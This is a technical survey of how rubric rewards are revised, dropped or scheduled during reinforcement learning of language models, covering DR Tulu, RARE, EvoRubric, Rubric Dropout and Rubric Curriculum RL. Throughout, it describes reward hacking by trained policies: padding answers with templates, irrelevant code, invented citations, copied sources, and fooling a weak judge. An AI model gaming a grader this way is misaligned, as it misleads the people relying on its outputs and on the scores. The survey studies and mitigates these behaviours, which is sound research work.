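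A small example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the policy has four possible answers, with true qualities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and gives each a probability of 25 percent. In the standard theory of training with a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each probability by e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 1, the probabilities become:

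| True quality of the answer | Correct rewards (%) | Two worst answers swapped (%) | Two best answers swapped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 24 | 24 | 64 |
| 3 | 64 | 64 | 24 |
| Average quality | 2.49 | 2.44 | 2.09 |

Both mistakes swap two neighboring answers, but the one at the top does about seven times as much harm. A saturated rubric causes mistakes at the top because it gives the best answers equal rewards.

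By this argument, criteria should distinguish between very good answers, but they need not change during training. In *Chasing the Tail*, a model refines rubrics by comparing strong and varied answers, which can come from other models. Rewriting the criteria during training helps because the answers come from the policy itself and show its current faults.

### DR Tulu's store of criteria

The best-known system of this kind is DR Tulu, an open model for *deep research*, in which a model searches for sources and writes a long report with citations. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, describe how they trained it. They posted the work in November 2025 and published it at ICML 2026. Their training method keeps a store of criteria for each question:

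1. Before training, software searches the web for the question. GPT-4.1 reads the results and writes the initial criteria, which stay in use throughout.
2. During training, the policy searches and writes a group of reports.
3. GPT-4.1 reads all the reports, the sources they found and the existing criteria. It can then add up to five new criteria. A positive criterion describes a strength that the rubric does not yet cover, and a negative one describes a fault.
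4. GPT-4.1-mini scores each report on every criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward is the weighted sum divided by the total of the positive weights.
5. The software deletes any added criterion on which all reports scored the same. It ranks the others by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps the top few for the policy's next attempt at the question.

The rubric writer has information that the policy lacked when it wrote each report. If one report contains an important finding that the others missed, that finding can become a criterion for all of them. The rubric writer can also see a problem that several reports share, such as copying sources word for word to make the citations look accurate.

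Shao and colleagues illustrate the method with a deliberately poor rubric. They trained Qwen3-8B, without search, on a single request for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model looks up documents before answering. The only initial criterion was that the survey should mention the paper that first proposed RAG, so a survey that did this would get full marks even if the rest was useless.

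During training, some answers contained Python code. One loaded a file of survey data and imported tools for comparing texts. A person writing criteria in advance would be unlikely to forbid this, but a model that reads the answers can detect the problem. The run with new criteria included some that penalized irrelevant code, and fewer of its answers contained code than in the run with the initial criterion alone.

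The selection step is simple, but it has a weakness. Suppose the policy writes eight surveys, and the rubric writer has added three criteria to the initial one:

| Criterion | Surveys it applies to | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Names the first RAG paper (initial) | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| Covers deep research systems | 4 of 8 | 0.50 |
| Contains irrelevant code (negative) | 2 of 8 | 0.43 |
| Cites a paper that does not exist (negative) | 1 of 8 | 0.33 |

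If the store has room for two added criteria, it keeps those about deep research and code and drops the one about invented papers, even though inventing a source is the most serious fault. This happens because the standard deviation is highest when a criterion applies to half of the answers, regardless of how important the criterion is. Rare but dangerous mistakes are therefore the most likely to go unchecked, unless the initial criteria cover them.

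### What DR Tulu gained

DR Tulu started as Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on about 16,000 examples, most of them from GPT-5. Reinforcement learning then raised its average score on four tests of long answers from 53.9 to 65.6. The best earlier open model, Tongyi DeepResearch, has 30 billion parameters and scored 50.0, while OpenAI's Deep Research scored 64.9. Part of DR Tulu's lead over other open models comes from one test that counts citations toward the score, because those models did not provide any.

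Most of the improvement did not depend on changing the rubric. When Shao and colleagues trained with only the initial criteria, the average on three of the tests was at most 2 points lower, though the gap widened as training went on. In a separate comparison of static rubrics, the average was 56.7 with criteria written after a web search and 55.6 with criteria that a model wrote from memory. The gain from searching first was therefore about half the largest gain from new criteria.

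### Criteria from differences between answers

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a slightly earlier method. A language model compares an answer from the current policy with one from a reference policy, lists the differences, and turns the useful ones into criteria that are added to the question's existing rubric. Suppose the current policy has started to end medical answers by claiming that they are complete, while the reference policy has not. The comparison shows this difference, and the comparing model can write a criterion that penalizes such claims before they become widespread.

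Rezaei and colleagues report gains of up to 8 percent over static rubrics on tests that included AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, GPQA and question sets with expert-written rubrics. Shao and colleagues object that a rubric writer without search can only use knowledge from its training, so the policy learns to rearrange familiar material but not to find new facts. This limitation matters for research reports, but much less for tone, organization or reasoning.

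### Replacing only what has saturated

DR Tulu and Online Rubrics Elicitation add criteria to a rubric, whereas RARE replaces existing ones. It replaces a criterion only if all eight scripts in the group got full marks on it. GPT-5.4 replaces up to three such criteria with new ones about differences between the scripts that the rest of the rubric misses, and the judge scores the same eight scripts on the new criteria. All other criteria and scores stay the same. RARE keeps criteria that every script fails because they may describe something the policy still has to learn.

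In one example, all eight scripts included every element the user had asked for. The replacement criterion was whether the ending explained the events before it. One script kept full marks because its final revelation accounted for the earlier clues. Another fell to zero because it called the ghost a fear of failure and left the supernatural events unexplained.

Tian and colleagues compared three kinds of replacement. Positive criteria describe a desired quality, negative ones describe a fault seen in the scripts, and the mixed version allows both. They also adapted DR Tulu's method to the same task:

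| Reward during training | Average script score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-4B) | 63.66 |
| Static rubric for each request | 71.98 |
| DR Tulu's method, adapted | 70.37 |
| RARE, positive replacements | 73.96 |
| RARE, mixed replacements | 74.63 |
| RARE, negative replacements | 75.80 |

These are averages over four training runs. Negative replacements gained 3.82 points over the static rubric. The adapted version of DR Tulu's method did worse than the static rubric, so new criteria alone were evidently not enough. However, a competing group made that adaptation, and it lacked the web search that supplies DR Tulu with new facts.

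GPT-5.4 wrote the replacement criteria and gave the final scores, so it may have favored scripts that suited its own criteria. Tian and colleagues therefore asked five computer science students to compare 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which policy had written them. The students preferred RARE in 38 pairs and the static policy in 13, with no clear winner in 9. The gains were smaller in other kinds of writing. On WritingBench, which scores answers from 1 to 10, RARE scored 8.34 and the static policy 8.26, with one training run each.

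A policy might forget a requirement once it leaves the rubric. To check this, Tian and colleagues scored new scripts on the replaced criteria at the end of training. About 90 percent of the scripts still got full marks on them, though all eight scripts did so for only 66 percent of the requests. The failures don't necessarily mean the policy forgot anything, because the method picks criteria to replace when all eight scripts happen to pass, so some later failures are expected. DR Tulu avoids the problem by keeping its initial criteria permanently.

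### Two copies of the same policy

Complete training runs can differ in many ways, so Tian and colleagues ran a more controlled test with a second version of RARE, which uses one shared rubric for each type of video and revises it five times per run. At the first revision, they made two copies of the policy. They trained one with the old rubric and the other with the revised one, using the same data in the same order. Both rubrics stayed fixed for the next 20 steps.

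The copy with the revised rubric led by 0.12 points after 5 steps and by 0.79 after 20, averaged over three types of video. Each type had only one pair of copies, so chance could account for some of the difference, but the revised rubric came out ahead in all three. Over full training runs, this version of RARE beat a static shared rubric by 1.08 points.

This is good evidence that the revised rubric was better for the policy at that point. It does not show that changing the rubric during training helps in itself, because each copy trained on a fixed rubric after the split. The revised rubric might have done just as well from the first step. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change a rubric without improving it, for example by dropping criteria at random, or compare adding criteria on a fixed schedule with using the full list from the start.

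### A policy that writes its own criteria

In Guan, Hu and colleagues' *EvoRubric* (2026), the policy learns to write criteria as well as answers. For each question, it writes eight answers and then four sets of criteria based on the differences between them. A frozen copy of the original model removes invalid criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B grades the answers on the rest. The policy earns a reward for criteria that are valid, separate the answers, and rank them much as the other three sets do. The set that agrees best with the others goes into a store of up to ten criteria for that question, while the initial rubric stays fixed.

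Guan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions and tested it on 500 HealthBench conversations that they had held back:

| Initial rubric | Who writes new criteria during training | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written | nobody | 38.89 |
| Model-written | an untrained Qwen3-8B | 39.53 |
| Model-written | GPT-4.1 | 42.25 |
| Model-written | the policy itself | 45.13 |
| Expert-written | nobody | 41.83 |
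| Expert-written | the policy itself | 44.64 |

Each score is an average over three runs. The gain of 2.81 points with expert-written rubrics is the more informative result, because it can't come just from repairing a poor first draft. Once the policy's own criteria were added, it made no clear difference who had written the initial rubric, since the gap of 0.49 points is smaller than the variation between runs.

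Learning to write criteria made a large difference to the policy's score, which fell from 45.13 to 41.58 when the policy still wrote criteria but got no reward for writing them well. Some of this effect may be independent of the reward for answers. The same network writes both the criteria and the answers, so practice in finding faults in medical answers could directly improve the answers it writes.

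Human raters gave more modest support. On 50 medical prompts, they preferred EvoRubric's answer 48 percent of the time and the answer from the policy trained with GPT-4.1's criteria 38 percent of the time, a difference of five prompts. They found EvoRubric's answers more concise and relevant, but less often chose them as the more complete.

The similarly named *EvoRubrics* (Ding and colleagues, 2026) sets the rubric writer against the policy instead. According to Chen and colleagues, it trains two adapters (small sets of weights added to a model) at every step.

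### Changing only the weights

POW3R is a more cautious variant that changes the criteria's weights during training but not their wording. A developer can therefore review every criterion in advance, and no model can add a false or irrelevant one later.

However, changing the weights can't make a saturated criterion useful again, because GRPO cancels its contribution at any weight. If only one criterion still separates the answers, raising its weight from 0.3 to 0.9 triples the differences between rewards, but a version of GRPO that divides by the spread of the rewards cancels the increase. Reweighting can therefore change what the policy learns only while at least two criteria still separate the answers and rank them differently. It also can't add a criterion that the rubric left out, such as DR Tulu's rule against irrelevant code.

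### How a rubric writer can go wrong

A model that keeps adding criteria can accumulate invalid ones. Guan and colleagues measured this by training EvoRubric without the frozen model that checks the criteria. Three annotators examined the stored criteria for 20 medical prompts and judged 39 percent invalid, compared with 5 percent in the full system. The most common fault was a conflict with medical facts, and others included invented requirements about style or length.

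On HealthBench, the unchecked version scored 43.13, only 2 points below the full system and still well above the static rubric. On LLMEval-Med, a Chinese medical benchmark, it scored 47.81, below the 49.25 of the model before training. A developer who looked only at HealthBench would have thought the faulty criteria did little harm.

Even with the check, the store became less useful over time. The share of its criteria that were valid, distinct from one another and not already covered by the initial rubric fell from 89 percent after the first pass through the data to 75 percent after the fourth. Agreement between sets of criteria also doesn't guarantee that they are correct, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge. For example, all four sets could agree perfectly because they all reward long answers.

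RACE has a different weakness. It trains the rubric writer on pairs of answers from groups in which the old rubric gave nearly equal rewards. The writer gets a larger reward when its new rubric widens the lead of the answer that scored higher under the old one. But when all the old rewards were exactly equal, a fixed tie-breaking rule decides which answer counts as better, so the writer is trained to produce criteria that support an arbitrary preference.

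### Scores under different rubrics

Changing the criteria changes what a reward means. In RARE, scripts that had full marks on the old criteria scored 0.82 on average on the negative criteria that replaced them. A reward can therefore fall because the rubric is stricter, or rise because the new criteria are easy, without any change in the quality of the answers.

The policy update is not affected, because all answers in a group are scored with the same rubric. But a developer can no longer use the reward curve to decide when to stop training or which of two runs went better. RARE limits the problem by giving each new criterion the same maximum score as the one it replaces, so rewards stay between 0 and 1 and no criterion gains weight. The difficulty of the criteria can still change, so researchers need an outside benchmark to measure progress, as they do with win-rate rewards.

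### Help from a stronger model

New criteria usually come from a model much stronger than the policy, and each one gives the policy more of that model's knowledge. A gain over a static rubric may therefore come from this extra teaching rather than from adapting the criteria as the policy changes.

EvoRubric's table gives the clearest evidence of this. When an untrained Qwen3-8B wrote new criteria throughout training, the HealthBench score was 0.64 points higher than with the static rubric, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. When GPT-4.1 wrote them, the score was 3.36 points higher. A changing rubric therefore brought almost no gain when the writer was no stronger than the policy, unless the writer was also trained.

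The problem is smaller in RARE, where GPT-5.4 also wrote the static rubrics after reading eight scripts per request. Computing use was also similar, since the replacements added only 7.8 percent more model calls. But GPT-5.4 saw the trained policy's scripts only in the RARE runs, which gave it more chances to pass on information about good scripts.

Shao and colleagues tested whether DR Tulu needs a stronger model to write its rubrics and judge responses. They used Qwen3-8B, the model they had started from, for both. After 1,000 steps the average score was 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models and 53.9 before reinforcement learning. Rubric training can therefore work without a stronger model. They didn't test a static rubric with Qwen3-8B as the judge, so the comparison can't show how much the new criteria contributed.

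### Varied rewards and varied answers

None of these four papers includes a policy entropy curve among its main results. They measure whether rewards differ within a group, which doesn't show whether the answers differ.

RARE shows that rewards can become more varied while the answers stay the same. The judge scored the same eight scripts each time, and in 78 percent of cases, replacing saturated criteria gave different scores to scripts that had previously tied. RACE measures the variety of answers, but uses it to decide which groups to learn from. In RACE, 24.5 percent of groups had identical rewards, and most of these groups had high scores. This could mean that the answers had become alike, or that the rubric was too easy for answers that still differed.

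When new criteria restore differences between rewards, GRPO can keep updating the policy, and such updates tend to lower entropy. The new criteria might keep answers varied by rewarding different qualities over time, but they could also reduce variety faster by favoring one answer in groups where all the answers would otherwise have scored the same.

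## Dropping criteria at random (Rubric Dropout)

Removing criteria at random changes a rubric during training without adding any knowledge from a stronger model. *Rubric Dropout*, an August 2026 paper by Minglai Yang and colleagues, mostly at Scale AI, tests this approach. The rubric has all its criteria from the start, and at each training step the software ignores a random subset of them. The name comes from dropout, which switches off random units in a neural network during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them.

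### One rubric over three steps

The judge grades each answer on the full rubric in a single call, so dropout doesn't change the amount of judging. The software then drops some criteria, always keeping at least three, and computes the weighted share of points earned on the rest. It drops the same criteria for every answer in a group, since otherwise an answer could score higher just because its remaining criteria were easier.

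Suppose the ibuprofen question has a rubric of six criteria and the dropout rate is 50 percent. One answer is tidy but leaves out the main medical points, and the other is detailed but badly presented:

| Criterion | Weight | Tidy answer | Detailed answer | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that ibuprofen can weaken the tablet's effect | 3 | missed | met | kept | – | kept |
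| Warns of harm to the kidneys | 2 | missed | met | kept | – | – |
| Suggests paracetamol | 1 | met | met | – | kept | kept |
| Advises asking a pharmacist | 2 | met | missed | – | kept | – |
| Uses plain language | 1 | met | missed | – | kept | kept |
| Is well organized | 1 | met | missed | kept | – | – |

The same two answers then get these rewards:

| Answer | Full rubric | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
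|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 0.50 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Detailed | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The detailed answer wins on the full rubric and at steps 1 and 3. At step 2, the tidy answer gets full marks because the draw removed both criteria it misses.

### Results by the reference judge

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RubricHub's medical and science questions, whose rubrics average nearly 30 criteria. GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge in Scale AI's earlier runs, supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to questions outside the training data. Mahmoud and colleagues had used a panel of three reference judges.

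The medical test was HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult HealthBench conversations. The science test was 368 questions from ResearchQA, a set of research questions with rubrics. The science test shares no questions with the training data, but it is closer to that data than the medical test is, because RubricHub's science questions also come from ResearchQA.

The table gives the reference judge's scores, averaged over steps 400 to 600:

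| Test and policy size | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| HealthBench-Hard, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| ResearchQA, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| ResearchQA, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| ResearchQA, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The paper's headline gains of "up to 3%" on HealthBench-Hard and 7% on ResearchQA are in percentage points. The relative gains are 13% and 14%.

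The headline medical result is not well supported. It comes from the 4B run that scored 26.2, but a second run with the same settings scored 23.1, slightly below the policy without dropout. This 3.1-point difference is larger than every other medical gain in the table. The larger science gains are harder to attribute to chance.

With 50 percent dropout, the gap between the two judges also shrank for the 8B policies, from 40.3 to 38.4 points in medicine and from 37.2 to 29.5 in science. This is largely the same result as the rise in the reference judge's score, because the training judge's score hardly changed. For the smallest medical policy, the gap widened slightly.

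In a wider test of dropout rates on the 8B medical policy, the gains were 0.6 points at 20 percent, 1.0 at 30, 0.4 at 40 and 2.0 at 50, with a loss of 0.5 at 60. The researchers recommend 30 to 50 percent. The test used one run per rate, which is too few to identify the best one.

Dropout slowed the decline in quality but didn't stop it. The 8B science policy peaked at 67.5 without dropout and then fell by 21.5 points. With 50 percent dropout, it peaked at 69.8 and then fell by 16.4 points. Stopping training at the peak would help far more than dropout, but finding the peak takes a reference judge that costs 20 times as much as the training judge.

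### Tests by other groups

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, tried dropout as a baseline for a method of their own, so they had no reason to favor it. They trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. The scores are again averages over steps 400 to 600:

| Test | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 67.4 | 68.7 | 69.5 |
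| ResearchQA | 79.6 | 81.8 | 81.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 40.7 | 43.9 | 45.0 |
| HealthBench | 53.8 | 55.5 | 55.3 |

Dropout helped in all eight comparisons and also raised the peak scores. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so the gain there can't come from exploiting a judge.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, found instead that dropping criteria hurt performance. To save on judging, they graded only a random half of the criteria, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. The share of criteria that the trained policy met, averaged over four datasets, was 2.3 points lower than with full grading.

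Both findings can be right. Yazdani and colleagues measured how well the policy learned the rubric, whereas the other tests measured quality beyond it. GPT-5.5 is also a much stronger judge than GPT-4o-mini. If GPT-5.5 makes few mistakes, dropout has little hacking to prevent and only deprives the policy of information. Nobody has tested dropout with a weak and a strong judge in otherwise identical runs.

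### Block Dropout

Rubrics often contain overlapping criteria. One RubricHub rubric, for a question about rolling a die, has three criteria about computing the probability and simplifying it to 1/2. If the software drops each criterion independently with 50 percent probability, all three disappear only one time in eight. Otherwise, at least one remains to reward the same content.

*Block Dropout* groups criteria with similar wording into blocks before training and drops or keeps each block as a whole, so the requirement they share disappears entirely about half the time. At the same 50 percent rate, it scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout in all six combinations of subject and model size. The 2.8 comes from the 4B medical policy, for which the researchers had two runs of each kind and compared the later ones. Averaging both runs cuts that gain to under 1 point. Still,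 the fact that Block Dropout did better in all six combinations is a fairly good sign that redundancy matters.

A block is a group of criteria, and the software still draws a new subset at every training step. Because the subset changes so often, the policy mostly learns from the average over subsets. Keeping each subset for many steps would give the policy more time to learn those criteria, but also more time to exploit them. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) changes its criteria at this slower pace, adding one every set number of steps.

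### What random removal changes in expectation

Averaged over many draws, a random subset rewards almost the same thing as the full rubric. Let U be the number of weighted points by which an answer beats its group's average on the full rubric, and u the same number on a random subset. If the software drops each criterion independently with probability f, then

E[u] = (1 − f) U

Var[u] = f(1 − f) Σ w_k² d_k²

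Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and d_k is the answer's verdict on that criterion minus the group's average verdict on it. The first line also holds when the software drops a fixed share of the criteria. In the ibuprofen example, the detailed answer leads the tidy one by 1 point on the full rubric. Its average lead over the 20 possible choices of three criteria is exactly half a point.

The reward from a single random draw of criteria also stays fairly close to the full reward. On a small sample of science answers, dropping half the criteria removed only 20 percent of the variation in rewards, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.89 with the full reward. Many criteria make no difference whether they are kept or dropped, because GRPO cancels any criterion that gets the same verdict for every answer in a group. Yazdani and colleagues found that 52 to 80 percent of criteria did.

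The researchers suggest that dropout works through the noise described by the second formula. This noise is greatest when an answer's lead depends on one heavily weighted criterion, so the policy should learn such narrow tricks more slowly than broad improvements. They call this an intuition, not an established mechanism. The formula gives the most noise at a dropout rate of 50 percent and equal noise at 40 and 60 percent, but the medical score rose at 40 percent and fell at 60. They attribute the fall to subsets of criteria too small to cover everything that matters.

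*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) links a reward model's accuracy to the flatness of the solution that training reaches. In a flat solution, small changes to the policy's weights hardly change the reward. Noise could also matter by steering training toward flatter solutions, but nobody has measured this for dropout.

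GRPO's division by the spread also changes the average advantage, as the paper acknowledges. In a group of two answers, the division gives the winner an advantage of +1 and the loser −1, however small the gap. The detailed answer wins with 10 of the 20 subsets, loses with 6 and ties with 4, so its average advantage is 0.2 instead of 1. Dropout therefore reduces the average advantage of an answer whose lead depends on a few criteria, while an answer that is better on every criterion still gets +1 each time.

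This effect could be strong late in training, when the judge was giving the policies about 92 to 98 percent of the available points. If the answers in a group differ on only one criterion, 50 percent dropout removes that criterion half the time. The answers then tie, and the policy learns nothing from the group. Training would therefore push the policy toward the last few points less often, and those may be the ones it can get only by fooling the judge.

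**Dropout may reduce over-fitting to templates.** Many RubricHub criteria, such as "well-organized", recur across thousands of questions. A policy can satisfy them all with one layout, and with dropout that layout is rewarded less reliably. The results fit this explanation. At step 600, the 8B science policy with 50 percent dropout met 55.9 percent of the criteria requiring comparisons, against 41.9 percent without dropout. For criteria requiring examples, the figures were 63.4 and 59.5 percent. Without dropout, answers late in training consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every late science answer ran to the length limit. Some of the large science gain may therefore come from preventing runaway length.

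None of these explanations requires the subset to change over time. The main runs covered the training data only about 1.3 times, so no question came up with a second random subset until roughly step 460. Until then, dropout was the same as randomly shortening each rubric once before training. The scores began to separate after their peaks, around steps 200 to 240, apparently before any question had come up twice. Xia and colleagues' runs covered their data three times, so their subsets did change, but they also weren't compared with runs that used a fixed random half.

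Xia and colleagues also got better results from a reward with no random changes. They sorted the criteria into a few broad qualities, such as factual reliability and communication style, normalized each quality's score within the group, and averaged the results with equal weights. This beat the better dropout rate by 2.9 points on Arena-Hard and 1.4 on ResearchQA, and about matched it on HealthBench. Dropout may work partly by reducing the influence of whichever quality has the most criteria, which a fixed reward can do directly.

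Changing the reward at every step does not guarantee an improvement. *Rubric Dropout* tested a simplified version of POW3R, the reweighting method from Tyagi, Guo and colleagues' *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (2026). In the medical runs, this version scored 27.0, which was 1.2 points below the unchanged rubric. In Yazdani and colleagues' experiments, POW3R beat the unchanged rubric by 0.9 points. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

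The researchers also describe the random subsets as an implicit ensemble, a set of different rewards that no single trick can satisfy. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) notes that ensembles of reward models reduce over-optimization but correlated errors can persist. All the subsets here share one judge, so if that judge accepts an answer's claims about itself, it will do so whichever criteria are kept.

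### Policy entropy

*Rubric Dropout* also reports policy entropy, as averages over steps 300 to 600 for the 8B policies, without curves:

| Reward during science training | Average policy entropy |
|---|---|
| Full rubric | 0.295 |
| 50% dropout | 0.347 |
| 50% Block Dropout | 0.356 |

Entropy was 18 percent higher with dropout and 21 percent higher with Block Dropout. The order was the same in medicine, but the differences were smaller. The researchers conclude that dropout keeps answers varied, and they support this with the entropy figures and a description of the templates. They do not measure how much the answers in a group differ.

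The templates could explain much of the difference in entropy. Repeated headers and lists are easy to predict, so a policy that fills its answers with them has low average entropy per token, even if its answers to the same question begin quite differently. Dropout may have kept entropy higher by reducing this kind of hacking. Smaller average updates could also have kept it higher. A run with a fixed random half of each rubric would test whether changing the subset matters, but it would need several passes over the data, since the two methods don't differ on the first pass.

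## Adding criteria one at a time with pairwise grading (Rubric Curriculum RL)

*Rubric Curriculum RL* starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps in a planned order, unlike random dropout. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues at the University of Oxford and Microsoft Research published the method, RcRL, at ICML 2026. Their paper is the main source of the claim that a non-stationary objective preserves policy entropy. Most of their experiments train Qwen3-4B to write short fiction.

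### The frozen judge and the schedule

The judge is a copy of the policy from before training. Motwani and colleagues keep it frozen, whereas Moonshot kept updating Kimi K2's critic. For each prompt, training works as follows:

1. The policy writes eight stories.
2. For each active criterion, the judge looks at all 28 pairs of stories and picks the one that is better on that criterion alone.
3. A story's score on the criterion is its win rate against the other seven.
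4. The reward is a weighted average of these win rates. The newest criterion has a weight of 1/2, and the earlier ones share the other half equally.
5. Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by the spread, updates the policy.

With k active criteria, where k is at least 2, the reward of story i is

R_i = ½ R_i(k) + Σ R_i(m) / (2(k − 1)), summed over the earlier criteria m = 1 to k − 1

Here R_i(m) is the story's win rate on criterion m. The fiction rubric has 13 criteria, which apply to every prompt:

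| Training steps | Newest criterion | Its weight | Weight of each earlier criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Follows the prompt | 1 | – |
| 101–200 | Coherent plot | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 201–300 | Depth of character | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 401–500 | Shows instead of telling | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| 1,201–1,300 | Originality | 1/2 | 1/24 |

The weights can reverse which story training favors. Suppose five criteria are active. One story beats six of its seven rivals on the newest criterion but an average of only three on the four earlier ones, so its reward is 0.64. Another beats one rival on the newest criterion and six on each of the others, so its reward is 0.50, the group's average. GRPO reinforces the first story but neither reinforces nor discourages the second. With equal weights, the second would have scored 0.71 and the first 0.51.

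Motwani and colleagues chose an interval of 100 steps between new criteria after training policies on one criterion each for 200 steps. The policies kept improving on their own criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked at around step 100 and then declined. The paper sometimes describes adding a criterion once the policy starts to overfit, but the software adds them at fixed intervals.

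Judging each criterion separately requires many comparisons. Once all 13 criteria are active, a single prompt takes 28 × 13 = 364. For larger groups, the researchers suggest tournaments, such as the Swiss system that Zhang and colleagues tried in *ArenaRL*.

The training runs were small, so "past 1,000 steps" is less training than it may seem. Motwani and colleagues list a batch size of 8 and use the TRL library. An example in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* shows that the library's batch size counts answers. With eight stories per prompt, each step would then use one prompt, and the full run of 1,300 steps would produce 10,400 stories. The same example, which copies the settings of a much larger project, generates 8,192 answers at a time.

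The last criteria added also had little time to affect the model. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, follows a cosine curve that normally falls to zero by the end of training. On such a curve, the rate falls to 14 percent of its peak by step 1,000. It would be at most 1.6 percent of its peak once originality is added at step 1,200.

### The generation-verification gap

The method relies on a model being better at judging stories than at writing them. Motwani and colleagues call this the *generation-verification gap* and define it as V(N) − G, where G is the expected quality of one story and V(N) is the expected quality of the story the model picks from N of its own.

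In a test of whether the gap exists, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B each wrote several stories per prompt, compared them in pairs and chose the one with the most wins. GPT-5.2, which served as the measure of true quality, preferred the chosen stories to stories generated without selection more than half of the time, even when the model chose from only two. The advantage grew with the number of stories to choose from and was larger for the 8B model.

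Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Motwani and colleagues cite *Mind the Gap* (2024) as evidence that the gap grows with model size on checkable tasks, but some of that study's results show no clear relation. When Qwen 1.5 models used a tournament to choose among their own answers to a set of mathematics problems, the gain was 3.6 percent for the 7B model, −1.0 percent for the 32B model and 6.4 percent for the 72B model.

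For a choice between two stories, the gap splits exactly into two factors:

Gap = μ × ν, where μ = E|Δ| and ν = E[|Δ|(q − ½)] / E|Δ|

Δ is the difference in quality between two stories that the policy writes independently for the same prompt, and q is the probability that the judge picks the better one. The first factor, μ, is *quality diversity*, the average size of the difference. The second, ν, is the judge's skill above chance, weighted toward pairs with larger differences.

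Suppose the policy writes good stories (quality 0.8) and weak ones (quality 0.4) equally often. Two stories differ in quality half the time, by 0.4, so μ is 0.2. If the judge picks the better story in 80 percent of those cases, ν is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the gap is μν = 0.06. Calculating the averages directly gives the same gap, since a single story averages 0.60 and the chosen one averages 0.66.

The gap can disappear because all the stories have become equally good or because the judge can no longer tell them apart. It can also become negative. If the judge in the example picked the better story only 40 percent of the time, its choices would lower the average quality by 0.02. Training would then reinforce worse stories because the judge prefers them, which is reward hacking.

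Motwani and colleagues also prove that training can improve the policy when the gap is positive. For a small, idealized update of size η, average quality rises by about (η/2) × Gap. With η = 0.1, the example policy's average quality would rise from 0.600 to 0.603.

The proof assumes that the judge's probability of preferring the first story and its probability of preferring the second add up to 1. A judge that favors one position violates this assumption unless the order of the stories is random. The proof applies to one step at a time and requires a positive gap at the current policy. The frozen judge may be good enough for stories written at step 1 but not for those written at step 1,000.

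Quality diversity is also different from entropy. Two completely different stories add nothing to μ if they are equally good. The theory supports keeping differences in quality, but it doesn't determine how varied the wording or plots need to be.

### Why the judge considers one criterion at a time

A second result concerns how much a verdict reveals about a particular criterion. Suppose a judge compares two stories on K criteria of equal weight and gives one overall verdict. A difference in dialogue then enters that verdict at only 1/K of its size. Motwani and colleagues measure the loss with Fisher information, which describes how precisely data can determine an unknown number:

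I_overall / I_single = α² × p_o(1 − p_o) / (p_s(1 − p_s))

α is the criterion's share of the overall verdict, and p_o and p_s are the probabilities that the first story wins the overall comparison and the comparison on that criterion alone. When both are close to one half, the fraction is close to 1 and the ratio is about α², or 1/K² for equal weights. With 13 criteria it is 1/169. Determining the difference in dialogue as precisely as one verdict on dialogue would therefore take about 169 overall verdicts.

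The calculation treats the differences on all other criteria as known, which makes the overall verdict look more informative than it is. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that both kinds of verdict follow the Bradley-Terry model with the same sensitivity. The overall judge in the model responds to the average of the 13 differences. If it responded to their sum instead, the factor of 1/K² would disappear.

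Even if the assumptions hold, the advantage applies only to learning about a single criterion. For average quality over the whole rubric, the same formulas imply that 13 separate verdicts, one per criterion, are exactly as informative as 13 overall verdicts. The policy also receives only a weighted sum of the separate verdicts for each story, in which the newest criterion accounts for half.

The result also doesn't depend on the schedule. If a judge considered all 13 criteria separately from the first step, only the weights would differ, and each verdict would be just as informative.

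### Results on fiction

The policy trained on 200 prompts, which the untrained model had written by working backward from existing short stories. The researchers compared RcRL with a baseline that combines a static rubric with absolute grading, which they named after *Rubrics as Rewards*. The baseline's criteria for fiction are general, and general criteria did no better than a plain rating in Gunjal and colleagues' medical experiment.

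In FictionBench, one of three fiction tests, GPT-5.2 compares a policy's stories with those of the original model. RcRL won 73.9 percent of comparisons and the static rubric won 57.5 percent. Each figure comes from only 40 pairs of stories, each judged seven times, so the standard error is about 7 points. Averages over five runs with different random seeds are more convincing. RcRL's average win rate rose to about 75 percent by step 1,300, while the static rubric's levelled off between 55 and 65 percent. The static policy's training reward climbed almost to the maximum over the same period.

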